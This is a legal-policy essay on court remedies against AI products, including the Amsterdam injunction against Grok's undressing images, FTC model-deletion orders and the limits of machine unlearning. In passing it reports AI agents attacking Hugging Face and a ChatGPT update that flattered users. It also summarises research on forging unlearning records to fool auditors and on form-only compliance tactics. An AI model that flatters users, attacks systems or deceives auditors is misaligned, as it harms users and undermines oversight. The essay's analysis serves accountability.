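The narrowest order forbids one type of output. A judge could borrow the test in Minnesota's nudification law. *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) summarises that test as whether the new image shows an intimate body part that the original photo did not. An inspector can mostly apply it by comparing the two images. The order leaves the rest of the product available, but it also allows similar harms. For example, a company could obey a ban on nude images and still let users edit a photo to show a colleague in a see-through top.

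Removing a feature is easier to check, because a button is either there or not. But the model may have another way to do the same thing. On 14 January 2026, X announced measures to stop people using Grok's account to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Two days later, the Guardian reported that its staff could still use Grok to turn photos of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. An order that covered only photo editing would not have applied to those videos.

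An order that bars a group, such as minors, from using a product protects the people who need it most without restricting anyone else. It does not protect an adult in a crisis or a 14-year-old who enters a false date of birth.

Limiting an order to one territory keeps the court within its own powers and lets other countries decide for themselves. The judge has to choose whether the order applies to users in the territory or to victims there. A provider can roughly identify users in a country by their IP addresses, though a VPN defeats that. Identifying where victims are is much harder, because the person making a fake nude of someone in Utrecht may be in Texas.

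An order against one model version fits the evidence best, since nobody can have tested a version that didn't exist yet, but it also becomes outdated fastest. xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, less than four months after the Dutch order against Grok. If that order had covered only the version then in use, it might have had no effect by the summer. An order that also covers later versions solves this but can be unfair to a company that has fixed the problem, so it needs to state the conditions under which the product can return.

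Withdrawing a whole product requires no definition of forbidden output, and anyone can check compliance by trying to log in. This suits an app whose only purpose is undressing people in images, or one whose dangerous function nobody can separate from the rest. Withdrawing a general chatbot burdens harmless users more than any other option. The remedy also depends on what counts as the product. Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants, and that X left Grok out of all three annual risk reports it has produced under the EU's Digital Services Act. She argues that the reports should have covered every variant, either as part of X or as a related system. A company that defines its service this narrowly for a regulator might do the same for a judge.

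The broadest orders bar a company from developing new models. They can apply before a model is on sale and cover harm done during testing, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but they don't affect existing products. They are also hard to define, because developers often keep training a model after its release. Florida has asked for an order barring new OpenAI models without independent guardrails. Before a judge could grant it, someone would have to define "new", "independent" and "guardrails".

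At every scope, a provider could obey the wording and defeat the purpose.

| Scope | How a provider could comply in form only | Wording that would help |
|---|---|---|
| One output type | Block the exact phrases the claimant used in its tests | Define the output by its content, however the user asks for it |
| One feature | Rename it, or move it to another app | Describe what the feature does and cover every route to it |
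| One user group | Ask for a date of birth and accept any answer | Require an age check with a maximum error rate |
| One territory | Block the website but leave the phone app working | List the routes, and specify whether the limit concerns users or victims |
| One model version | Release the same weights under a new number | Cover the weights, anything the company builds from them, and their successors |
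| The whole product | Relaunch it under another brand | Cover products that do substantially the same thing, whatever their name |
| Further development | Call a new model an update | Define the training by the computing power it uses, adding separate runs together |

Under Rule 65(d), a federal injunction also binds the company's employees and anyone else who knows about the order and actively helps the company break it. A sister company that relaunched a banned chatbot on the developer's behalf could be in contempt even if the order didn't name it.

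### The Amsterdam order against Grok

The Amsterdam District Court (2026) combined several of these scopes in its order of 26 March. Dutch law let Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sue in the public interest without naming individual victims. It sued X.AI, which develops Grok, and the two companies that run the social network X. The Irish company X Internet Unlimited Company runs the network in the European Economic Area and the UK, and X Corp runs it everywhere else.

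The dispute began on 29 December 2025, when Elon Musk announced that X users could edit pictures there with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to PPC Land (2026), the group classified a sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million to make these estimates. The sample contained almost 13,000 sexualised images but only 101 that seemed to show children, so the estimate for children is much less certain.

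Offlimits demanded on 4 February that the companies stop, and got no reply until after it had sued. On 6 March the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed such images. On 9 March, the day the two sides met, Offlimits gave Grok a photo of a real man and got back a video of him undressing. Grok did not check whether he had consented. Offlimits also generated images of a fictional girl who it said was about 14. One was clearly sexualised but not nude, and the judge did not decide whether it was illegal.

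The companies answered that they had repeated the prompts and that Grok's built-in version on X had refused them. This did not reassure the judge. A refusal on X is weak evidence about the separate Grok app, which the judge had already noticed was missing from the companies' description of their new safeguards. A categorical denial was also hard to reconcile with the companies' concessions that nobody could guarantee 100% compliance and that they had not tested prompts mentioning minors' ages because such tests are illegal.

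Offlimits' single video proved that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they did. That was enough in this case because the companies had claimed that failure was impossible and the judge only had to find reasonable doubt about the safeguards. A company that admitted to a low failure rate and produced good test results would be harder to beat in court.

X.AI also argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge held that this did not matter for an injunction because X.AI controls what Grok can do and is best placed to prevent the images, regardless of who is liable for them.

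| Company | What the order forbids |
|---|---|
| X.AI | Generating or distributing sexual images in which Grok fully or partly undresses people who live in the Netherlands without their express consent; making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing child sexual abuse images in the Netherlands |
| X Corp | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok is breaking the ban on undressing images |
| X Internet Unlimited Company | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok is breaking either ban |

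The best part of this design is that the judge ordered X to remove Grok only for as long as Grok breaks a ban. The companies can therefore keep the whole product by fixing one function, and they risk losing more than that function if they don't.

The ban on undressing images protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is, because the judge reasoned that the harm occurs where the victim lives. The judge had no such link for images of fictional children, and so had no power over X Corp's distribution of them abroad. Offlimits (2026) maintains that Grok may no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world, because Grok doesn't check where the people in the pictures live. *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported a similar argument from the group on the day of the ruling. Offlimits is probably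 right that a worldwide block is the only reliable way to comply, but its legal claim goes too far, since a fake nude of someone living in Belgium, made in Belgium, would not breach the ban on undressing images.

The bans also specify no acceptable failure rate. Read literally, they make a single forbidden image a breach, even if a user spent hours trying to get it. The companies claimed they had made such images impossible, and the judge reasoned that if so, they would owe no penalties. But the companies had also told the court that nobody could guarantee this. Dutch law reduces the problem slightly. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 1964 that a broadly worded ban covers only acts that beyond serious doubt fall within it, given the judge's reasons. A court can also suspend or reduce a penalty if compliance proves impossible.

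Each company must confirm in writing to Offlimits how it has complied, but none has to supply test results or let anyone inspect its safeguards. Offlimits itself therefore has to keep testing Grok. Two of these reporting duties also cite the wrong paragraph. X Corp has to confirm that it has obeyed paragraph 5.4, which sets X.AI's penalty, and the Irish company has to confirm that it has obeyed paragraph 5.6, which is X Corp's reporting duty. The translation did not introduce these errors, since they are also in the Dutch original from Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026). The meaning is clear enough, and a Dutch court can correct an obvious slip, but a reluctant company could use the errors to delay its report.

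By early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on an appeal, or to have found any of the three companies in breach.

### What the penalty costs

Each company owes €100,000 for every day, or part of a day, on which it breaks the order, up to €10 million. A company that broke the order every day would reach that cap after 100 days. If Offlimits had formally served the judgment at once and the penalty had started on 27 March, the hundredth day would have been 4 July. The bans would remain in force after that, but a company that broke them would owe no further penalty unless Offlimits persuaded a court to set a new one.

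On the day of the ruling, €100,000 was worth $115,350, according to The Star's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026). One cap is therefore about $11.5 million, and all three total about $34.6 million. xAI's parent company, SpaceX (2026), reported revenue of $7.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, a period that covers most of those 100 days. SiliconANGLE attributes $2.56 billion of that to the AI business, including $1.6 billion from cloud services. PPC Land cites an estimate of $1.25 billion for X's advertising revenue in 2025.

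| Revenue | Average per day | Time to earn one cap | Time to earn all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX as a whole | $85.7 million | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| SpaceX's AI business | $28.1 million | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| AI business without cloud services | $10.5 million | 1.1 days | 3.3 days |
| X's advertising in 2025 | $3.4 million | 3.4 days | 10 days |

SpaceX could easily afford the penalty. According to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026), it had already set aside $354 million for probable losses in lawsuits. That is about ten times the three caps combined.

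The penalty is stronger than it looks next to total revenue, because it only has to exceed what the company gains by disobeying. Fake nudes of Dutch people probably earn far less than €100,000 a day. But if X.AI can comply only by disabling the function worldwide, it would weigh the penalty against what the function earns worldwide. It would also consider the risk of losing markets. *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (Reuters, in The Star, 2026) reports that SpaceX told investors the investigations might cost it access to some markets. Losing a whole market would probably worry SpaceX more than €10 million.

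The flat daily rate is a bigger weakness than the size of the cap, because a company pays the same for one forbidden image a day as for 100,000. An estimated 270,000 or so sexualised images were produced each day in early January. If every one had breached the order, the penalty would have been 37 cents an image. Minnesota's law, now on hold, sets a maximum fine of $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), and 24 such fines would exceed the Dutch cap for one company.

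A judge could also make the penalty grow. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington ordered Twitter (now X) to hand over data from Donald Trump's account or pay a fine of $50,000 for the first day, with the fine doubling every day after that. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. A €100,000 penalty that doubled daily would pass €10 million in total on the seventh day. A penalty this steep is fair only if the order is very clear, because the company has no time to argue about what the order means.

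### Turning a demand into an order

Suppose a state wins its case against a company whose chatbot has urged teenagers to hurt themselves. The state asks the judge to order the company to "stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm in minors". Few people would object to that aim, but most of the wording is open to dispute. "The chatbot" could mean the app or the model behind it. "Encouraging" might include a sympathetic reply to a girl who says that cutting calms her down. The company may not know which users are minors. "Stop" sets neither a deadline nor a tolerable number of failures.

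A judge could sign something closer to this:

1. This order covers Pal on every app, website and other service through which Example AI offers it, and any later version or replacement, whatever its name.
2. A "minor's account" is one whose holder has given an age under 18, has mentioned an age or school year that implies it, or is probably under 18 according to Example AI's own age-estimation system.
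3. Pal must not send a minor's account any message that urges or dares the user to injure or kill themselves, praises them for doing so, gives a method, presents self-harm as a solution to their problems, or offers to help hide an injury or a plan from others.
4. Pal may express sympathy, give factual information about mental health, and discuss books and news. If the user mentions wanting to self-harm, Pal must give the contact details of a crisis service and must remain available to talk.
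5. Example AI must comply within 21 days.
6. An independent tester, whom the court appoints and Example AI pays, will then hold 2,000 conversations with the public version of Pal through accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds. The tester will use scripts that Example AI has not seen, and at least a quarter of the conversations must run to 50 messages or more. Two clinicians will check each conversation against clauses 3 and 4.
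7. If more than [a set share] of the conversations break clause 3 or clause 4, Example AI must close open-ended chat on all minors' accounts until Pal passes a new test.

The missing figure in clause 7 depends on how serious each failure is and on the statistics of testing. The figure of 2,000 conversations is also only a placeholder.

Clause 3 is designed to be enforceable at the kind of hearing the *LabMD* court imagined. Two experts reading a transcript would usually agree on whether Pal gave a method or dared someone to use it. They might still disagree about whether it presented self-harm as a solution, so a careful judge would add a few examples of messages that do and messages that don't.

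Clause 4 guards against the easiest way to comply in form only, which is to end every conversation that contains the word "suicide". Pal would then score very well on clause 3 but would cut off a teenager when they most need help.

The tester in clause 6 uses ordinary accounts and scripts that Example AI hasn't seen, so the company can't pass by blocking a few known prompts. The court would also have far more evidence than one video. For child sexual abuse images, the order would have to appoint someone with legal permission to run the tests, since X.AI could not lawfully run them itself. Clause 7 copies the Amsterdam order by making the company lose a larger part of its product only if it fails to fix a smaller part.

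Clause 2 still has a loophole. Example AI would have fewer minors' accounts to protect if it never estimated its users' ages, so the clause gives it a reason not to. The judge could close the loophole by requiring age estimation, but would then have to decide how often the system may mistake an adult for a child.

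## Ordering the deletion of data and models

The sample order for Pal would let its developer keep the model and repair it. Under a model deletion order, a company must destroy every model it built from data it had no right to use. US regulators developed this remedy for privacy cases, which it suits better than cases about unsafe products.

### Why deleting the data is not enough

Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model on a million photographs it obtained without permission. If a regulator makes it delete only the photographs, the company keeps almost everything it wanted, because the finished model can recognise faces without them. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that such companies "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" developed from it (quoted in Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, 2024). Disgorgement is the older legal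 term for making a wrongdoer give up its gains, which in this case means making the company destroy the model.

The law professor Tiffany Li calls the trace that data leaves in a trained model an "algorithmic shadow". In *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), she considers destroying models as a way to remove that trace, but warns that the remedy could hurt small companies most, because a large developer can afford to train again.

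The usual wording covers any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" from the data. Read literally, it would require a company to delete a model trained on a billion lawful photographs and one unlawful one. This is partly fair, since the company chose to mix them and nobody can calculate how much each photograph contributed to the model. But a judge who has to keep an order no broader than necessary would probably hesitate to apply that wording to a general-purpose chatbot. No US court appears to have ruled on the point in a contested FTC case, because the companies either settled or never responded.

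### The FTC's orders from 2019 to 2026

The first company to face the remedy was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required it to destroy the data and anything even partly derived from it, including "any algorithms or equations". The company had ten days from the order's effective date, but it was in no position to comply because, according to the Benton Institute, it had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and did not respond to the complaint. Compliance was more likely from the quiz's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, and the consultancy's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, who accepted similar duties in settlements that the FTC described in its opinion on the case.

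The FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum involved a working product. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever, used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition, and later renamed itself Paravision. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. The company also had to destroy face embeddings, the lists of numbers a system uses to compare faces, unless the user had consented to them.

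In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra wanted to deprive wrongdoers of technology they had built by unlawfully collecting images of people's faces. He called the deletion requirement an "important course correction", according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. Google had earlier paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook $5 billion over its privacy controls, but both had kept their algorithms.

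Paravision lost very little. It told Biometric Update that it had closed the Ever service in August 2020 and released a new model without any Ever data a month later, before the FTC announced the settlement. Paravision (2021) reported that this newer technology ranked first among American, British and EU suppliers in a US government face recognition test. The remedy allows a company to build a lawful replacement, as Paravision did. But Paravision also kept its staff and whatever they had learned from building the first model, which an order to delete files cannot take away.

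Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* says the FTC promised to publish the company's report after a privacy group asked for it. In the January 2022 report, Paravision confirmed that it had deleted the models. Mintz takes this to show that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The confirmation is good evidence, because lying under penalty of perjury is a serious risk for a company and its officers, but it is still the company's own statement. Paravision also said its new training images came from public datasets, consenting employees and contracted suppliers.

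In 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to children's data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had marketed a weight-management app to children as young as eight. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data they had collected illegally and "destroy any algorithms derived from it", as FTC chair Lina Khan said in the Justice Department's announcement. A settlement with the education company Edmodo followed in 2023, and the Rite Aid case came after that.

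The FTC has since become less keen on ordering deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures", although "all options are definitely on the table". On the day he spoke, in March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, that required no deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require it either. A June 2026 order against an education company did require deletion, but *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026) mentions only unnecessary data, not models.

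OkCupid gave nearly three million user photographs to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted them, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how long it had used those models, or whether other models derived from them still exist.

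### Rite Aid

The Rite Aid order comes closest to a safety order, because the FTC objected mainly to what the system did to people. From about 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft or other crimes. Staff uploaded pictures to a watchlist, including security camera stills and photos from employees' phones. When the system matched a customer to the list, employees got an alert, usually with instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

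The FTC alleges that the matches were often implausible. In one five-day period, the system matched shoppers to the same person's picture more than 900 times, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx uploaded a picture that produced over 1,000 alerts in the next few months, nearly 5% of the chain's total for that period. Shops around Los Angeles generated 99% of that picture's alerts.

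Because of these errors, employees searched customers, accused them in front of their families and turned them away without their medicines. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* describes an 11-year-old girl whom staff stopped and searched after a false match. The burden also fell unevenly. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not, according to the complaint, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

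Rite Aid could have found the problem by testing. The FTC says the company never asked its first supplier whether anyone had measured the system's accuracy, even though the supplier had disclaimed any promise of accuracy in its contract. Rite Aid also kept no proper record of which alerts had been wrong.

Rite Aid settled without admitting the allegations. A federal judge entered the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued its own matching order on 5 March, according to the FTC's *Decision*. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its shops or online for five years. Within 45 days the company had to destroy the photographs and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Within 60 days it had to tell outside companies that had received this material to delete it too, and ask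 for written confirmation. Government bodies were exempt, so the order did not cover any pictures Rite Aid had passed to the police.

Deleting the watchlist protected the people on it, but it would not have made the system accurate. The false matches came from bad pictures, untested software and staff who trusted it too much. The terms for later use deal with those causes, and they would have applied to face recognition after the ban and to other biometric surveillance, such as voice recognition, straight away:

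- Before using a system, and at least once a year afterwards, Rite Aid had to test it under realistic conditions, measure how often it was wrong and check whether the error rate differed by race, sex, age or disability.
- It needed scientific evidence that the results were likely to be accurate.
- At least once a month it had to review the watchlist and remove any picture that had caused two or more errors. That rule would probably have caught the Bronx picture within weeks.
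- It generally had to notify people whom it added to a watchlist or acted against, and answer their complaints.
- It had to stop using the system if it had reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm and it had not promptly fixed the problem.

These are sensible terms, and few other AI orders are as detailed, but they have two weaknesses. The order sets no maximum error rate, so Rite Aid and the FTC could have disagreed about what "likely to be accurate" meant. Rite Aid would also have run the tests itself, since the order required an outside assessor only for information security.

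Nobody will find out how well the terms work, because Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition more than three years before the settlement. It had also closed all its shops by October 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025), with more than three years of the ban left.

### Clearview AI and orders from abroad

All the companies in the FTC's settlements were within its reach. Clearview AI, a New York company, was outside the reach of the regulators in several countries that ordered it to delete data. It had copied billions of pictures of faces from websites and social networks, and it sells police forces a search engine for them. The regulators found it had no right to collect the pictures and ordered it to delete those of their residents.

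| Regulator | What it ordered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2021 | Stop collecting; destroy Australians' images and face data within 90 days | Clearview dropped its appeal in 2023; the regulator decided in 2024 not to take further action |
| British Columbia, 2021 | Stop offering the service there; make best efforts to stop collecting and to delete | A court upheld the order in December 2024 |
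| Italy and Greece, 2022 | Stop collecting and delete; fines of €20 million each | No public sign of compliance |
| UK, 2022 | Delete UK residents' data; fine of £7.5 million | A tribunal cancelled both in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction; a higher tribunal reversed that in October 2025 |
| France, 2022 | Stop collecting and delete within two months; fine of €20 million | The regulator demanded another €5.2 million in 2023, having received no proof of compliance |
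| Netherlands, 2024 | Stop the violations; fine of €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continuing | The regulator said it would look into making the directors personally liable |

Clearview says that EU law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It had about 3 billion images in early 2020, and the Dutch regulator put the number at more than 30 billion in 2024.

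Clearview was much more willing to leave a market than to delete data. It stopped serving Canadian police in 2020, while regulators were still investigating. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to stop selling database access to most private businesses across the US. Withdrawal is also easier to verify than deletion, because police forces notice when a search engine stops working, while no one outside Clearview can tell whether it has deleted a particular face from its database.

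Clearview also argued in British Columbia that it could not tell from a photograph where someone lived. This argument has some force, and Anthropic had similar trouble determining its users' nationality in June 2026, but it is a weak excuse for a company that created the problem by collecting everyone's pictures without asking. A regulator that cannot identify its own residents in a database has good reason to ask the company to delete the whole database, although a foreign court is unlikely to enforce that.

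### Why deletion is an awkward safety remedy

A model deletion order depends on the data being unlawful, but dangerous behaviour often comes from lawful data. A model can learn about nerve agents from published chemistry papers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and it said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Those ratings were lawful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did not need stolen data to learn how to hack.

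A model trained on unlawful data can also be safe. For example, one trained on pirated cookbooks would still give decent recipes. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 required it to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded but let it keep its models, because the judge had already held that training on books could be fair use.

The two problems overlap most clearly in sexual images of children. In 2023 researchers at Stanford confirmed that LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators, included links to more than 1,000 such images. Destroying a model trained on them is easy to justify but may not remove the danger, because a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two.

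A company that still has the data can retrain a deleted model. An order therefore needs to cover both the data and the model, and to forbid collecting the data again. Even such an order does little if the material is on the public internet, where another developer can copy it. For an unsafe product, a judge would usually do better to forbid the unsafe behaviour, and to order deletion only where the data itself causes the harm.

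### Destroying, retraining or unlearning

Destroying the model is the simplest option to write into an order, but it is also the most wasteful, because it removes everything the model learned from lawful data and ends every harmless use.

The company can instead retrain from scratch without the unlawful data. Researchers treat this as the standard for judging other methods. If A is the training procedure, D is all the data and F is the part to forget, an unlearning method U is exact when

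U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D without F)

Training involves random choices, so the definition compares the range of models each route could produce rather than two particular models. Retraining automatically meets the definition if the company can find all of F, which is difficult when the same photograph appears under several file names.

A company can save computation by retraining only the part of a model affected by the deleted data. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, split the training data into separate groups, trained a small model on each and combined the models' predictions by vote. To remove one item, a company retrains only the small model trained on it. This was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than retraining everything for two fairly simple datasets, but only 1.36 times faster for a harder image-recognition task.

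The saving disappears when the unlawful data is widely spread. If a company has S groups and must remove k items scattered at random, the expected share of groups it has to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

With 20 groups, removing one item means retraining one group, but removing 60 means retraining about 19. Removing three million dating photographs would almost certainly mean retraining all 20. The method works best if the developer puts doubtful data in its own group from the start. FlexOlmo, a language model that Shi and colleagues described in 2025, has a structure of this kind, in which each data owner trains a separate module that the developer can later leave out.

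The cheapest option is approximate machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model, typically by training it to do badly on the unwanted material while keeping its other abilities. The results look good in ordinary tests, but the unwanted knowledge often returns when the model is modified. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness left it with 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% after they compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely, a routine step for running models cheaply. Che and colleagues (2025) could undo leading unlearning methods with 16 steps of further training.

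Leaving the data out from the beginning seems to be much more durable than unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training, and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. The two results are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a judge should not treat unlearning as equivalent to retraining. A possible compromise is to train a fresh, partly randomised model to imitate an unlearned one. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that this came close to the robustness of full retraining with 60–80% of the computation.

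Even perfect unlearning might not achieve what a court wants. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. In the paper's example, a developer could delete every picture of Spider-Man and still have a model that draws him from a description, because the model has learned about red suits, webs and superheroes from other data. A filter could block the drawing but leave the training data's influence on the model in place. An order based on privacy or property rights usually needs removal, while one based on safety mostly needs effective suppression. The judge should state which one the company must achieve.

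### Derived models, backups and saved outputs

A company usually has more than one version of a model. These may include versions fine-tuned for particular customers, older checkpoints from the training run, and smaller models trained to imitate the large one, a process called distillation. The words "in whole or in part" probably cover a fine-tuned version, which contains most of the original weights. They are less certain to cover a distilled model, which may contain none of those weights and may never have been trained on the unlawful data.

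A distilled model can still inherit traits that don't appear in its training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones. A company therefore can't show that a distilled copy is free of the original model's unwanted traits just by checking that its training text contained nothing objectionable.

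An order should define a model's descendants by how they were developed. It could cover every model that started from the withdrawn model's weights, and every model that the company deliberately trained to imitate it. Text written by popular chatbots is now all over the internet, and nearly every new model has learned from some of it, so a sensible order would exclude models whose developers picked up such text by accident.

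The order should treat backups separately because companies often keep them in large archives from which they cannot easily remove one file. It could let a backup expire on its normal schedule, but set a final date and ban the company from restoring the model in the meantime. If the company encrypts its backups with separate keys, it can make the file unreadable at once by destroying its key.

Saved outputs can also retain information from the data. A chatbot service may store common answers, and a face-search service stores embeddings, the numbers its network produces from each face. Deleting someone's photographs and embedding would remove that person from Clearview's search results, even if the network stayed the same. The Everalbum order was right to name embeddings separately.

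Other legal duties can delay deletion. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The FTC's order against Everalbum let the company keep material that another law required it to preserve, but the company had to tell the FTC exactly what it was keeping and why, and delete it within 30 days of the duty ending.

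### What anyone can verify

A company that reports it has deleted a model may mean that it erased a file, that no copy exists anywhere, or that the data no longer affects any product, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

It is easy to prove that a company deleted a particular file. Before deletion, an inspector can record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The inspector then watches the company erase the file that matches the hash and checks the storage system's logs.

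No test can prove that every copy is gone, because an employee can carry a large model out of the building on a portable drive. The FTC relies on sworn statements, and a regulator can also examine access logs, question staff and ask cloud providers what they hold. It may also be able to recognise a surviving copy later. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) compared the weights of 21 public models in pairs and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. To use a test like this, the court would need something to compare a suspect model with, so it might have to keep a sealed copy of the model it ordered destroyed.

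The hardest thing to prove is that the data no longer influences the model. An obvious approach is a membership test, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text or picture, such as unusual confidence about it. Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried some of the strongest known tests on language models, using far more computing power than most auditors have. In realistic conditions, the tests scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A negative result is very little evidence that the data's influence has gone, though a positive one might justify further questions.

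Inspecting the weights also cannot show whether a company has unlearned the unlawful photograph. Training shows a model small batches of data, and each batch shifts the weights slightly. Thudi and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a different batch can produce almost the same shift. A company could therefore write a false training record that omits the photograph but leads to nearly the same weights, then claim to have unlearned the photograph without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can only check the procedure a company followed.

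Baluta and colleagues (2023) examined training steps that the earlier method had classed as forgeable because a different batch gave nearly the same weights. They proved that no other batch could have produced exactly the same weights. The small errors in a forged record also grew as training continued. An auditor who demands an exact match can therefore catch some forgeries, but ordinary differences between computer chips can also keep an honest record from matching.

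Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. They studied two ways of catching a company that falsely claims to have removed data from a model. In one, people hide a marker in their own data and later check whether the model still reacts to it. In the other, an auditor replays the company's record of how it removed the data. They designed procedures that could pass both checks while preserving much of what the model had learned from the forbidden data. One method is to choose permitted data that changes the model in almost the same way as the forbidden data would.

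The more promising approach is to check training as it happens. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the developer commit in advance to its data, code and the source of its random choices, and save checkpoints during training. An auditor then reruns a few segments. A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen, which also helps the auditor check whether the developer trained it on the declared data. The method caught every attack known at the time, but it could miss a small amount of undeclared data, and the researchers tested it on models far smaller than today's leading ones.

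That method doesn't work if the developer kept no such records. For an existing model, a judge who needs the data's influence removed should order the company to retrain from an agreed list of data while an auditor watches, or to destroy the model. Approximate unlearning is acceptable only where the aim is to change the model's behaviour, which tests can check directly. For future models, legislators could require developers to keep training records that an auditor can replay. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is too general to show whether one person's photographs were included.

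## Taking the product out of use, and what happens to users

Most withdrawal orders stop people from using the model but leave it intact. How quickly use stops depends on how the product is delivered. A fast shutdown can hurt users who rely on the product for work or companionship.

### Switching off each kind of product

People can usually reach a hosted model in at least two ways, through the provider's own app or website and through other companies' software, which sends requests to the model over an application programming interface (API). The provider can shut off each one separately. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's four days later. Months later, developers could still use a fixed version from November 2024, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). An order to "withdraw GPT-4o" would not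 have made clear which versions it covered, so a judge should list every version by its technical name.

The provider also has to notify any cloud company that sells the model from its own servers. If the model runs agents, a sudden cut-off could stop one halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database. Unless the agents themselves are the danger, the provider can avoid this by first refusing new tasks and giving agents already at work an hour to finish or undo what they have started.

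A provider can also withdraw a model from only some conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional chat, whichever model the user had picked. A court could require the same for conversations about self-harm and leave the model available for everything else. That would disrupt far fewer people than a shutdown, but it only works if the system recognises those conversations.

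A provider can block users in a territory by checking the country of their payment card or phone number as well as their IP address. OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy when the country restricted ChatGPT in 2023, according to *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers. If a foreign provider refuses to block users, the government has to ask internet companies to block the provider's address.

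Excluding minors takes longer because the provider must first work out which users are minors. In late 2025, Character.AI gave itself about four weeks to end open-ended chat for under-18s and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime.

Removing an app depends on Apple and Google, or on the developer's cooperation. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

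The times below are rough estimates for companies that cooperate.

| Step | Who has to act | Typical time | What remains in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a hosted model and its API | The provider, and any cloud company that sells the model | Minutes to hours | Versions and sister products that the order doesn't name |
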